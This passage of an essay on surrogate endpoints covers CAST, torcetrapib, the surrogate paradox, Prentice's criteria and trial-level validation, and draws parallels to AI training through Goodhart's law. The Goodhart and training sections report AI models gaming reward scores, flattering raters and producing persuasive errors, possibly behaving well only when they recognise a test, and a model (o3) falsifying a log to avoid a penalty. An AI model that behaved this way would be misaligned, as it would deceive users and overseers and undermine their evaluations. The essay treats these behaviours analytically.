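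- The treatment did harm by another route, which the marker did not register.
- The abnormal reading was protective, and correcting it removed a defence.
- The effect reversed beyond a point, so that some improvement helped and more did damage.
- The average hid a harmed minority.
- The system could respond to the measurement, so its score rose for reasons other than better behaviour.

| Case | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
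| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rhythm drugs (CAST) | Another route: slower conduction let dangerous circuits persist | Fairly good |
| Milrinone | Another route: arrhythmia or overworked muscle | Uncertain |
| 546C88 in septic shock | Another route: the heart pumped less blood | Fairly good |
| Fluid boluses for children | Protective reading, or another route such as a weakened heart | Uncertain |
| Large breaths on a ventilator | Another route: overstretched lungs | Good |
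| Torcetrapib | HDL not a cause, plus harm by another route | Good for both, but the lethal side effect is unknown |
| Strict HbA1c target (ACCORD) | Another route, or a harmed minority | Very uncertain |
| Strict glucose target in intensive care | A minority with severe low blood sugar, or another route through insulin | Uncertain |
| High haemoglobin targets | Reversal beyond a point, or another route through the hormone | Uncertain |
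| Safflower oil in Sydney | Another route: oxidised linoleic acid | Very uncertain, as is the harm itself |
| Beta-carotene in smokers | Blood level not a cause, plus harm by another route | Good for the first, uncertain for the second |
| Iron and folic acid in Pemba | Protective reading, with harm mainly to children who had enough iron | Uncertain |
| Venetoclax and PI3K inhibitors | Another route: infections and immune damage | Fairly good |
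| Optimising against a reward model | Reversal beyond a point | Good, but with a model in place of human raters |
| Training on human approval | Response to the measurement: wrong answers became more convincing | Good, in small models |
| The GPT-4o update | Response to the measurement: flattery earned approval | Fairly good, but OpenAI changed several things at once |
| Anti-scheming training | Response to the measurement: the model may recognise tests | Uncertain, and nobody has shown that behaviour got worse |

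The table lists harm by another route in every medical row except iron, partly because investigators tend to assume that a treatment did something the marker missed when the marker improves and deaths rise. The best-supported of these explanations rest on separate evidence. For example, later drugs that raised HDL without torcetrapib's side effects did not raise deaths, and large breaths had damaged animals' lungs before the trial in patients.

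If a marker does not cause the disease, a treatment can improve the marker without helping patients. This does not explain why deaths rose with torcetrapib and beta-carotene, so each needs a second explanation.

### Fleming and DeMets's diagrams

In their 1996 paper, Fleming and DeMets drew the ways a surrogate can fail as small diagrams with arrows for causes. In the ideal case, the disease causes death only through the marker, and the treatment affects death only by changing the marker:

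disease → marker → death

They then drew diagrams of four departures from this. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) redrew the diagrams with newer examples.

**The marker does not affect the outcome.** The disease causes both. A pregnant woman with HIV is more likely to infect her baby if her CD4 count is low. Giving her interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, late in pregnancy would raise her count. Fleming and Powers argue that it would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in her blood causes both the low count and the risk. A drug that suppresses the virus would be a better choice, and the virus level a better marker.

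**The disease causes harm through several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that includes the marker.** The treatment then looks better on the marker than it is. A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a placebo. One cut cases by 85% and the other by 58%, yet the weaker vaccine produced more of two leading antibodies, so a researcher who compared the vaccines by those antibodies would have picked the wrong one. The stronger vaccine had extra components, which probably set off immune responses that the two antibody tests did not measure.

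**The treatment can work by a path that doesn't affect the marker.** Measuring only the marker would then miss the benefit, as the laboratory test of bacterial killing would have done for interferon gamma.

**The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process.** These off-target effects act directly on the outcome and can be harmful. Of the four diagrams, this is the only one in which a treatment that improves the marker can raise deaths; in the others, the treatment at worst has no effect on deaths.

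Even a marker on the causal path to the outcome can mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Fleming and Powers describe two drugs that dissolve the clot in a heart attack, reteplase and alteplase. Half an hour after treatment, alteplase had fully restored blood flow in 39% of patients and reteplase in 27%. After an hour, reteplase was ahead, by 51% to 37%. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heart muscle dies quickly without blood, so alteplase's early lead may have cancelled out reteplase's later one.

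Fleming and Powers attribute almost all the harmful cases to off-target effects, including the heart rhythm drugs, torcetrapib, the high haemoglobin targets and ACCORD. That is convincing for torcetrapib but less so for ACCORD, where they suggest low blood sugar as a possible off-target effect. Low blood sugar is the intended effect of a glucose-lowering drug taken too far. It counts as a separate route only because HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over months and does not show a few hours of dangerously low levels.

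The size of an off-target effect matters as well as its existence. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, distinguishes lethal side effects that are independent of the surrogate from those that grow with it. Suppose each 10% improvement in progression-free survival prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients. If side effects kill 5 per 1,000 whatever the drug's strength, a drug with a 10% improvement saves 5 lives per 1,000 and one with a 30% improvement saves 25. The surrogate overstates the benefit but still ranks the drugs correctly. If side effects instead kill 12 per 1,000 for each 10% improvement, the weaker drug causes a net 2 deaths per 1,000 and the stronger one causes 6, so the drug with the better surrogate result is the more lethal one.

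### The surrogate paradox

An arrow in these diagrams shows that one thing affects another, but not whether the effect is the same size at every level of the marker or in every patient. A treatment can therefore raise deaths even when it acts only through a marker that is good for everybody.

Suppose patients' survival depends only on a marker with three levels.

| Marker level | Survival | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
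| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% | 70% |

Suppose every patient starts with a marker level of 1 and an 80% chance of survival. A treatment raises the marker to 2 in 70% of patients, whose survival rises to 90%, and lowers it to 0 in the other 30%, whose survival falls to 20%. The average marker level rises from 1.0 to 1.4 (0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2), but overall survival falls from 80% to 69% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 90%). This happens even though the treatment has no side effects and a higher marker is better for every patient, because patients whose marker falls lose 60 percentage points of survival, while those whose marker rises gain only 10.

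In this example, the treatment does harm whenever it lowers the marker in more than one patient in seven. The average marker level still rises as long as the treatment lowers it in fewer than half of them, so the average is misleading anywhere between those two shares. If survival instead rose in equal steps with the marker, at 20%, 55% and 90%, average survival would rise whenever the average marker level did. It would be 55% for untreated patients and 69% for treated patients.

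Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, review the work on it since Chen, Geng and Jia first derived criteria for it in 2007. In 2013 VanderWeele identified three sources of the paradox, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate:

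1. Might the treatment harm patients directly, without going through the surrogate?
2. Might something else produce the link between the surrogate and the outcome?
3. Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The direct harm in question 1 is the off-target effect in Fleming and DeMets's last diagram.

Question 2 concerns confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Confounding can make a useless marker look useful, and it can also make a harmful change look beneficial. This may have happened in the Normal Hematocrit trial. According to Fleming and Powers, each additional 10 points of haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death, but more patients died with the higher target. However, direct harm from large doses of the hormone would produce the same results.

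Question 3 covers the worked example, where most patients gained a little and the rest lost a lot. It also covers cases where survival depends on the marker in some patients but not others. Suppose a drug raises a marker by 10 points in the 70% of patients whose survival does not depend on it. In the other 30%, it lowers the marker by 10 points, which reduces their chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The average marker rises by 4 points, but the drug causes 6 more deaths per 100 patients, even though raising everyone's marker by 10 points would prevent 6.

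Strict glucose control in intensive care is the nearest real case to the worked example. It moved average glucose towards normal, but for every 100 patients, 6.3 more had severe low blood sugar and 2.6 more died. If low blood sugar caused all the extra deaths, it killed about two in five of the extra patients who had a severe episode. That seems too many, so harm to this minority is probably only part of the explanation.

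#### Conditions that rule out the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together guarantee that the paradox cannot occur:

- Patients with a higher marker do better.
- Whatever cut-off one chooses, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated patients to be above it.
- Among patients with the same marker reading, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

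The proof takes two steps. Let p(s) be the share of a group at marker level s and v(s) the survival rate at that level, with a subscript 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. Then

treated survival = Σ p₁(s)v₁(s) ≥ Σ p₁(s)v₀(s) ≥ Σ p₀(s)v₀(s) = untreated survival

The first inequality holds because treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same reading. The second holds because treatment only moves the group's readings upwards, towards levels with better survival. In the worked example the second inequality fails, with 69% on the left and 80% on the right, because only 70% of the treated patients are above level 0, compared with all of the untreated patients. A short trial could detect this by reporting how the whole distribution of readings changed, not only the average.

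The condition about patients with the same reading is much harder to check. In FEAST, the trial of fluids for children in shock, the other two conditions appeared to hold, but at both circulation readings, children who had received a bolus were more likely to die than children with the same reading who had not. The investigators knew this only because they had counted deaths, and researchers use surrogates to avoid waiting for deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that researchers can at least test, because they involve only observed data. But data on one drug cannot rule out a side effect that only the next drug has.

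#### Harm to individual patients

A treatment can also raise average survival and still kill some of the people who take it. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a version of the paradox based on the number of people harmed instead of on average effects. It occurs if the number of people the treatment harms exceeds the number whose surrogate it worsens plus the number for whom a better surrogate is itself harmful. The worked example does not meet this definition, because the treatment harms only people whose marker fell. In the extreme case, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still kills some patients, so it must have harmed them by another route.

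Researchers usually cannot count these people directly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. Suppose half of the untreated patients end a trial at marker level 0 and half at level 2, and the treated patients divide in the same way. The trial's data would be the same whether the drug changed nobody's level or moved every patient who would have been at 2 down to 0 and every patient who would have been at 0 up to 2.

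### The variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made his observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people have since applied it to almost any measure that someone tries to control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms, which can occur together.

#### Regressional

No proxy is perfect, so a high score partly reflects the goal and partly reflects error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player is probably not the best.

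If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and are independent, the expected value of the goal is

expected goal = score × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²)

where both are measured from their averages, and σ_G and σ_E are the standard deviations of the goal and the error. With equal standard deviations, someone who picks a candidate 3 points above average should expect 1.5 points of real quality. The result is disappointing but not harmful, since a higher score still means higher expected quality.

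Picking the most promising drug from several small trials selects partly for luck. This problem, called regressional error, is why Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark hidden from their AI agents. Regressional error alone cannot explain any of the excess deaths in the medical cases.

Heavy selection can be merely useless or do harm, depending on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law, and prove that the rarest and largest errors determine which one occurs. Suppose one AI answer in 10,000 exploits a scoring flaw that raises its score more than any real quality could. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers has about a 1% chance of choosing such an answer, but one who picks from a million will almost certainly do so. The extra searching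 is wasted if these answers are of ordinary quality and harmful if they are worse.

#### Extremal

A relationship that holds over the usual range of a measure may break down outside it, which is called extremal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons. The relationship may have been only an approximation, such as a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, or the relationship itself may change past some point, as the one between height and wind speed does at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

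Gao and colleagues' reward model experiments fit this variant best, since quality rose and then fell as the answers became less like those in the reward model's training data. Among the medical cases, the beta-carotene trials come closest, because the supplement raised blood levels far above any in the observational studies. High haemoglobin targets may fit too, because partly correcting anaemia helps patients. But if the hormone used to raise haemoglobin does the harm, the relevant extreme is its dose, not the haemoglobin level.

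CAST does not fit. The drugs reduced extra beats to levels that are common in healthy people, and those patients still died.

#### Causal

Acting on a proxy can break its correlation with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest kind of case "metric manipulation" and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. Raising HDL with a drug looks much like this, since a CETP inhibitor does not make patients leaner or more active.

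Gao and colleagues include in the same category a reward model that learns to favour long answers. They note that in their experiments this effect would look the same as regressional error, so a curve of scores is not enough to tell which of the two occurred.

Causal failure explains why a treatment does not help, but it does not explain the extra deaths from torcetrapib or in most of the other medical cases. The most common cause of harm in these cases, an off-target effect, fits none of the four variants of Goodhart's law well, because the law is about what happens to a measure when people put pressure on it. Torcetrapib would have raised aldosterone even if nobody had measured HDL or tried to raise it. The HDL readings mattered only because they led people to give the drug.

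#### Adversarial

In the last variant, someone else responds to the measure to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, an agent with different goals knows which measure the regulator will use and exploits it. In the other, the regulator offers a reward based on the measure, and the agent finds an unintended way to earn the reward. They call the second a cobra effect, after a possibly invented story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

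Doctors and companies, unlike drugs, can deliberately pursue a target. American hospitals' quality scores once depended on keeping patients' glucose low, which gave staff a reason to lower it past the point where patients benefited. There is no evidence here that staff did this.

Training on approval closely resembles a cobra effect. Developers reward a model for answers that people like, and the model learns to produce flattery or persuasive errors, which earn the same reward as good answers. The anti-scheming results raise the other possibility, that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. If cautious behaviour in recognisable tests earns a higher score, training will make it more common, however the model behaves elsewhere, so such behaviour does not show that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

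Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments, because the models were too weak. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could manipulate the score. OpenAI's o3 has since falsified a log to avoid a penalty, so the warning now applies to models people use.

### How training differs from a drug

Torcetrapib raised blood pressure as an accidental result of its chemistry, and would have been just as likely to do so if Pfizer had judged the drug by some other blood test. A trained model's faults depend more on the measure used, because each round of training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly through a flaw in the scoring. The remaining errors therefore tend to be the ones the measure is worst at detecting. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programs became better at passing the two or three simple tests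 that judges usually ran, and hardly better at anything else.

Medicine also selects for the marker, but much less intensively. Companies screen many molecules and develop those with the best readings, and doctors in CAST could try more than one drug on a patient until the extra beats disappeared. If candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average with ten candidates and nearly 5 with a million. A model goes through far more rounds of selection than any drug, though these figures don't carry over exactly because training is not a series of independent draws.

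Patients and language models also differ in how much they respond to being measured. Some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it, and some people take their pills only in the days before an appointment. But a language model can change its answer because the question looks like a test, whereas a patient's cholesterol is the same whether or not the blood sample is for a trial.

A correlation between score and quality measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to what training will do. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, argues that a surrogate should be judged by whether its gains continue to match gains in the target as optimisation proceeds. The invented curve used earlier for reward models, quality = d(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance from the original model, shows why. Quality rises from 1.6 to 2.1 as d goes from 2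 to 3, but falls from 2.4 to 2.1 as d goes from 6 to 7. If the reward model's score rises steadily throughout, a developer who compared score and quality at every whole step from 0 to 7 would find a strong correlation of 0.83, even though the last two steps made the model worse.

AI researchers have one advantage in finding causes. They can retrain the same model and change only the source of the reward, as Wen and colleagues did when they replaced approval with correctness. They can also edit a model's reasoning and watch what it does next. Nobody could give CAST's patients a version of flecainide that suppressed extra beats without slowing the heart's electrical wave.

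## How surrogates are validated and how often they fail

Doctors can rarely separate a drug's effect on a marker from everything else the drug does, so researchers have to compare the marker with deaths in trials that measured both to decide whether it can stand in for them. For many markers in use, nobody has made that comparison.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A marker is a surrogate for death only if a test of whether the treatment changes the marker is also a valid test of whether it changes the death rate. He turned this into two main requirements. The marker must predict death, and among patients with the same marker history, the death rate must not depend on the treatment:

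death rate given marker and treatment = death rate given marker

The treatment's whole effect on deaths must show up in the marker. He also had to exclude treatments whose effects on the marker exactly cancel out, such as those that raise the risk for some patients as much as they lower it for others.

Prentice shows how demanding this is with breast cancer screening trials, in which researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. If it included small tumours, screened women might do better after an "advanced" diagnosis because doctors had found the tumour sooner.

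Researchers often test the criteria by checking four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* sets out for a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the marker, the two must be correlated, and the effect on the outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the marker. A small trial can meet the last condition because it has too little data. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio for death of 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98), and adjusting for the marker changes this to 0.90 (0.73 to 1.10). The adjusted effect is no longer significant, so the marker meets the condition. But the drug's effects that don't act through the marker could still be lowering the death rate by 27% or raising it by 10%.

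Confounding can also distort the adjustment in a large trial, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. FEAST's comparison of children with the same circulation reading had this weakness.

Even a marker that passes validation is a valid surrogate only for the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, says Prentice's definition made people take validation seriously, but thinks it may also have made them too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate. Few drugs act entirely through one measurable marker, but a marker that captures most of the effect can still be useful.

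### Comparing effects across trials

Statisticians now usually ask whether treatments that improve the marker more also prevent more deaths. This relationship, called trial-level surrogacy, can be absent even when the marker predicts very well which patients will die. For example, HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease, but in the four large trials of CETP inhibitors, the rise in HDL had almost no relation to the effect on cardiovascular events.

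To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the effect on the marker on the horizontal axis and the effect on deaths on the vertical axis, and fit a line. Here are five invented trials of drugs that lower a marker.

| Trial | Fall in marker | Fall in death rate | Fall predicted by the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 7.4% |
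| C | 30% | 9% | 12.0% |
| D | 40% | 18% | 16.6% |
| E | 50% | 21% | 21.2% |

The line is

fall in death rate = 0.46 × fall in marker − 1.8

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the effects on deaths that the line accounts for. The average fall in the death rate is 12%, and the squared distances of the five results from that average add up to 230. Their squared distances from the line add up to 18.4, so R² is 1 − 18.4/230, or 0.92. R² ranges from 0, when the marker is no help in predicting the trials' results, to 1, when it predicts every result exactly.

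A new trial will not fall exactly on the line, so a prediction needs a range. If a drug lowers the marker by 30%, the 95% prediction interval runs from a 3% to a 21% fall in deaths. If it lowers the marker by 15%, the interval runs from a 4% rise to a 15% fall. The surrogate threshold effect, about a 23% fall in this example, is the smallest effect on the marker for which the whole interval shows a benefit (Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*). Kemp and Prasad object that researchers can try many thresholds until one seems to work by luck. That is a good objection to cut-offs found by trial and error, but this calculation gives only one threshold.

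Suppose drug E had a lethal side effect, so that deaths rose by 10% even though the marker still fell by 50%. R² drops from 0.92 to 0.06, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, and no threshold exists. If researchers have only the first four trials and drug E is the next drug, they cannot tell from their plot that it will raise deaths. Relying on trial-level surrogacy therefore means predicting that the next drug will resemble the earlier ones, and torcetrapib shows how that prediction can fail.

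Five trials are also too few. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses medicines, uses the correlation R, the square root of R². According to Kemp and Prasad, it considers a surrogate proven only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, and disproven if the upper end is 0.7 or less. In the first version of the example, R is 0.96 but the lower end of the interval is about 0.5, so the marker would count as unproven. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but they keep a handful of trials from deciding whether a surrogate is valid.

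A few cancer surrogates do well on this test. Across 15 trials of drug treatment after surgery for colon cancer, R² between time without recurrence and overall survival was 0.9. But a review of 65 pairings of a cancer surrogate with survival classed the correlation as strong in only 15, moderate in 16 and weak in 34. Even these figures may be unreliable, because only 5 of the 36 validation studies in the review tried to find every relevant trial, and those 5 could get data from only 352 of the 684 trials they identified.

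### How often surrogates hold

For *Two Decades of Cardiovascular Trials With Primary Surrogate Endpoints*, Bikdeli, Punnanithinont and colleagues (2017) took 220 trials from three leading medical journals and searched for later trials that measured clinical outcomes for the same treatments. The treatment had improved the surrogate in 157 of the 220 trials. The table compares these results with those for the 36 cancer drugs whose follow-up Kemp and Prasad cite.

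| After a good result on the surrogate | Cardiovascular trials | Cancer drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later trial showed a benefit | 24 | 5 (longer survival) |
| Later trial did not | 20 | 18 |
| No later trial found, or effect unknown | 113 | 13 |

The surrogate result was confirmed in 55% of the cardiovascular cases and 22% of the cancer cases for which there was an answer. The cardiovascular figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 40% to 69%. Neither figure can be generalized to all surrogates, because companies choose which treatments to test further and most of the cardiovascular ones never got a prominent outcome trial. The cancer figure is probably too low, since a trial can easily miss a real gain in survival when patients live for years after progression. But only one of those 18 drugs was shown to improve quality of life. Two made it worse, six made no difference,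 and the evidence for the other nine was mixed or missing.

Bikdeli and colleagues found only three treatments that failed on the surrogate and later helped patients, and they suggest that surrogates may be better at ruling out a benefit than at showing one. That seems too strong, because by their counts only about 15 of the 63 trials without a good surrogate result were followed by an outcome trial, and three is about one in five of those.

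#### Heart attacks as a surrogate for death

A treatment's effect on nonfatal heart attacks can be a poor guide to its effect on deaths, even though people who survive a heart attack are more likely to die later. O'Fee, Deych and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Nonfatal Myocardial Infarction as a Surrogate*, pooled 144 trials of treatments for coronary artery disease, with 1,211,897 patients. The trial-level R² was 0.02 (0.00 to 0.08) for deaths from any cause and 0.11 (0.02 to 0.27) for cardiovascular deaths, below the 0.8 the researchers had required.

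This result shows that a fall in heart attacks is not enough to conclude that a treatment saves lives. In ACCORD, the strict blood sugar target reduced non-fatal heart attacks, but deaths rose. Heart attacks could still affect survival. Many of these treatments changed deaths only slightly, so much of the variation between trials is chance. If chance accounts for 80% of that variation, even a perfect surrogate would have an R² of only about 0.2 unless the analysis corrected for it. Preventing heart attacks is also still worthwhile, since a heart attack matters to the patient even when it isn't fatal.

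*Correlation Between Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction, Mortality, and Quality of Life*, a narrower analysis, has a very different result. It covers 12 trials that compared two ways of restoring blood flow to the heart, bypass surgery and opening the artery from inside. Heart attacks around the time of the procedure correlated fairly well with later deaths (R² 0.72). R² was 0.93 when the definition of a heart attack required a large rise in a blood marker of heart damage, and the correlation disappeared with looser definitions. Prentice would expect a surrogate to work best when all the trials compare the same two treatments, as these did. But the sample is small, and splitting it by definition leaves even fewer trials for each estimate.

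### No benefit and more deaths

When a surrogate fails, patients have usually taken a useless drug and borne its side effects and cost. Bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer is a typical case. It delayed progression by 5.9 months, but later trials found no gain in survival or quality of life and considerably more side effects. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

Fewer drugs raise deaths, but those tested in CAST were not the only heart rhythm drugs to do so. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of six trials of quinidine, which doctors used to prevent the return of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. After a year, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of the others, but 2.9% of those on quinidine had died, compared with 0.8% of the others.

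Nobody knows how often treatments that improve a surrogate also raise deaths. The 20 cardiovascular treatments that failed their outcome trials include both useless and harmful ones, and Bikdeli and colleagues do not count them separately in their summary. Famous cases can't be used to estimate the rate either, because harmful treatments get more attention than useless ones. People remember torcetrapib, which raised deaths, far better than evacetrapib, which merely failed to help. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*, a survey of opinion, goes too far when it says "many medicines" approved on surrogates were later shown to be harmful.

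The list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out harmful treatments that never had an outcome trial. Georgiopoulou, Fonarow and colleagues examined 1,224 cardiovascular trials in *Trends in utilization of surrogate endpoints*. Trials with a surrogate as the main outcome typically had 187 patients, compared with 1,028 for those with a clinical outcome. A trial of 187 people would be too small to detect all but the most extreme increase in deaths.

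### Surrogates that worked

#### HIV viral load

In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, would be a misleading surrogate, because the new protease inhibitors reduced it sharply but only briefly. Doctors then began combining three drugs, which kept the virus down for years. In ACTG 320, a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, 1.4% of those on three drugs died, compared with 3.1% of those on two.

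The Concorde trial found no benefit from starting zidovudine early, but starting modern drug combinations early does help. The START trial (2015) randomised 4,685 people with high CD4 counts to begin treatment at once or wait. There were 42 serious illnesses or deaths among those who began at once and 96 among those who waited. Viral load probably works so well as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease and the drugs have few other effects large enough to outweigh the benefit of suppressing it. Regulators now routinely accept viral load as a surrogate.

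#### Blood pressure

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, use blood pressure as an example of a well-supported surrogate, citing a pooled analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 people. Each 10 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure reduced major cardiovascular events by about 20% and deaths by about 13%.

This evidence also resolves much of Fleming and DeMets's doubt about calcium channel blockers, which doctors were prescribing widely before any large trial had tested their effect on heart attacks in people with high blood pressure. When the ALLHAT trial compared one of them, amlodipine, with a diuretic, the rates of death and heart attack were about the same for both drugs, but heart failure was 38% more common on amlodipine. In another part of the trial, heart failure was twice as common on doxazosin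 as on the diuretic, far more than the small difference in blood pressure could explain. So although lower blood pressure was a good sign that treatment would help, it was a poor guide to which drug was best.

#### LDL cholesterol and statins

Trials of statins with about 170,000 participants found that each 39 mg/dL fall in LDL reduced deaths by about 10% and major vascular events by about a fifth. This is some of the firmest evidence for any surrogate, but it covers only statins. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* reports that the thickness of artery walls in the neck also met most of the criteria for a surrogate in statin trials, but warns that other kinds of drug would need their own analysis.

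Researchers validated all three markers in large trials that counted illness and deaths instead of relying on the markers. Because of those trials, researchers can now save time by using the markers.

### The case for speed

*Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress, argues that good surrogates bring effective drugs to patients years earlier and make companies willing to develop them. A patent runs from about the time of discovery, so each extra year of trials leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. The essay cites a 2015 study which found that 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways as well, so shorter trials may not explain all of the difference in spending.

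The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the HIV epidemic. It allows the agency to approve a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and a further trial then checks whether the benefit is real. This worked for HIV because the drugs reached dying patients early and later trials confirmed that they saved lives.

Whether early approval saves lives overall depends mostly on whether that second trial is done. Suppose 10,000 patients a year die of some disease, and waiting for evidence on deaths would delay a drug by four years. Over those four years, early approval saves 8,000 people if the drug cuts deaths by a fifth and kills 8,000 if it raises them by a fifth. If helpful drugs are more common than equally harmful ones, as they probably are, early approval saves lives overall. But if nobody runs the second trial and the harmful drug stays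 in use for 20 years, it kills 40,000 people, as many as early approval of five helpful drugs would save.

Often that trial is never done, or its result is ignored. Between 2009 and 2014 the FDA approved drugs for 55 cancer uses based on surrogates, and Kemp and Prasad report that 36 of these had no trial-level validation. Thirty of the 55 were ordinary approvals, which don't require proof of a benefit afterwards. Kemp and Prasad would allow an unvalidated surrogate only for rare or dire diseases with few treatments, and only once a trial of survival or quality of life has finished recruiting. That seems a sensible compromise, because patients get the drug early and its approval can't draw volunteers away from the trial.

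Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows what can happen otherwise. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although earlier trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the company later withdrew the drug, which had cost $56,000 a year at launch. (Lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, did slow decline modestly in a later trial, so the marker may not be worthless.)

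The Institute for Progress agrees that many surrogates in use are weak. It cites a 2024 review of 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, there was no published pooled analysis linking effects on the marker to effects on patients, and only 3 had consistently strong support. The Institute blames a system that is strict with new markers and lenient with old ones. In 2013, researchers began seeking the FDA's formal acceptance of bone density as a surrogate for fractures, using data from trials others had already run. The FDA formally accepted it in December 2025. Some caution was reasonable, because sodium fluoride had increased bone density without preventing fractures, but a twelve-year delay is hard to defend.

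### Reporting rules

Readers cannot judge a surrogate unless the trial report identifies it as one. CONSORT-Surrogate, which Manyara and colleagues published in 2024, modifies nine items in the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials and adds two. To choose the items, they surveyed trial investigators, patients, regulators and others in 30 countries, 195 of whom rated the proposed items in the first round. They then settled the disputed items at a meeting.

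The checklist responds to calls for authors to state that their main outcome is a surrogate, explain why they used it and discuss its limits. A companion checklist for trial plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, gives two examples of how authors justify their choice. One cites a correlation between arterial stiffness and later heart disease, which is not enough to justify it. The other cites the right kind of evidence, pooled trials in which lowering blood pressure prevented cardiovascular events and deaths.

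One item in the reporting rules concerns telling participants that the trial uses a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues found no trial report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial plan. The rules do not require researchers to change a trial's design or use a valid surrogate, but they encourage recording deaths and other important outcomes as secondary measures. Recording these outcomes could help more than changing how reports are worded, because pooling many small trials may reveal a harm that none could detect alone.

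### Surrogates predicted by AI

Researchers have begun to use AI predictions of an outcome as surrogates for it. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) train a model on untreated patients to predict, for example, heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then give the model each treated patient's ECG from before and after treatment. If the recordings are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so both predictions refer to the same date. They estimate the treatment's effect as the average difference between the two predictions.

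The method relies on six assumptions. Researchers can check some of them, such as that the treated patients' ECGs resemble those in the training data. The most important assumption is that a given ECG predicts the same risk for a treated patient as for an untreated one. This is Prentice's requirement again, and researchers cannot check it without observing outcomes. A model trained on untreated heart attack survivors would probably have learned that fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, and could have given the drugs in CAST a good score.

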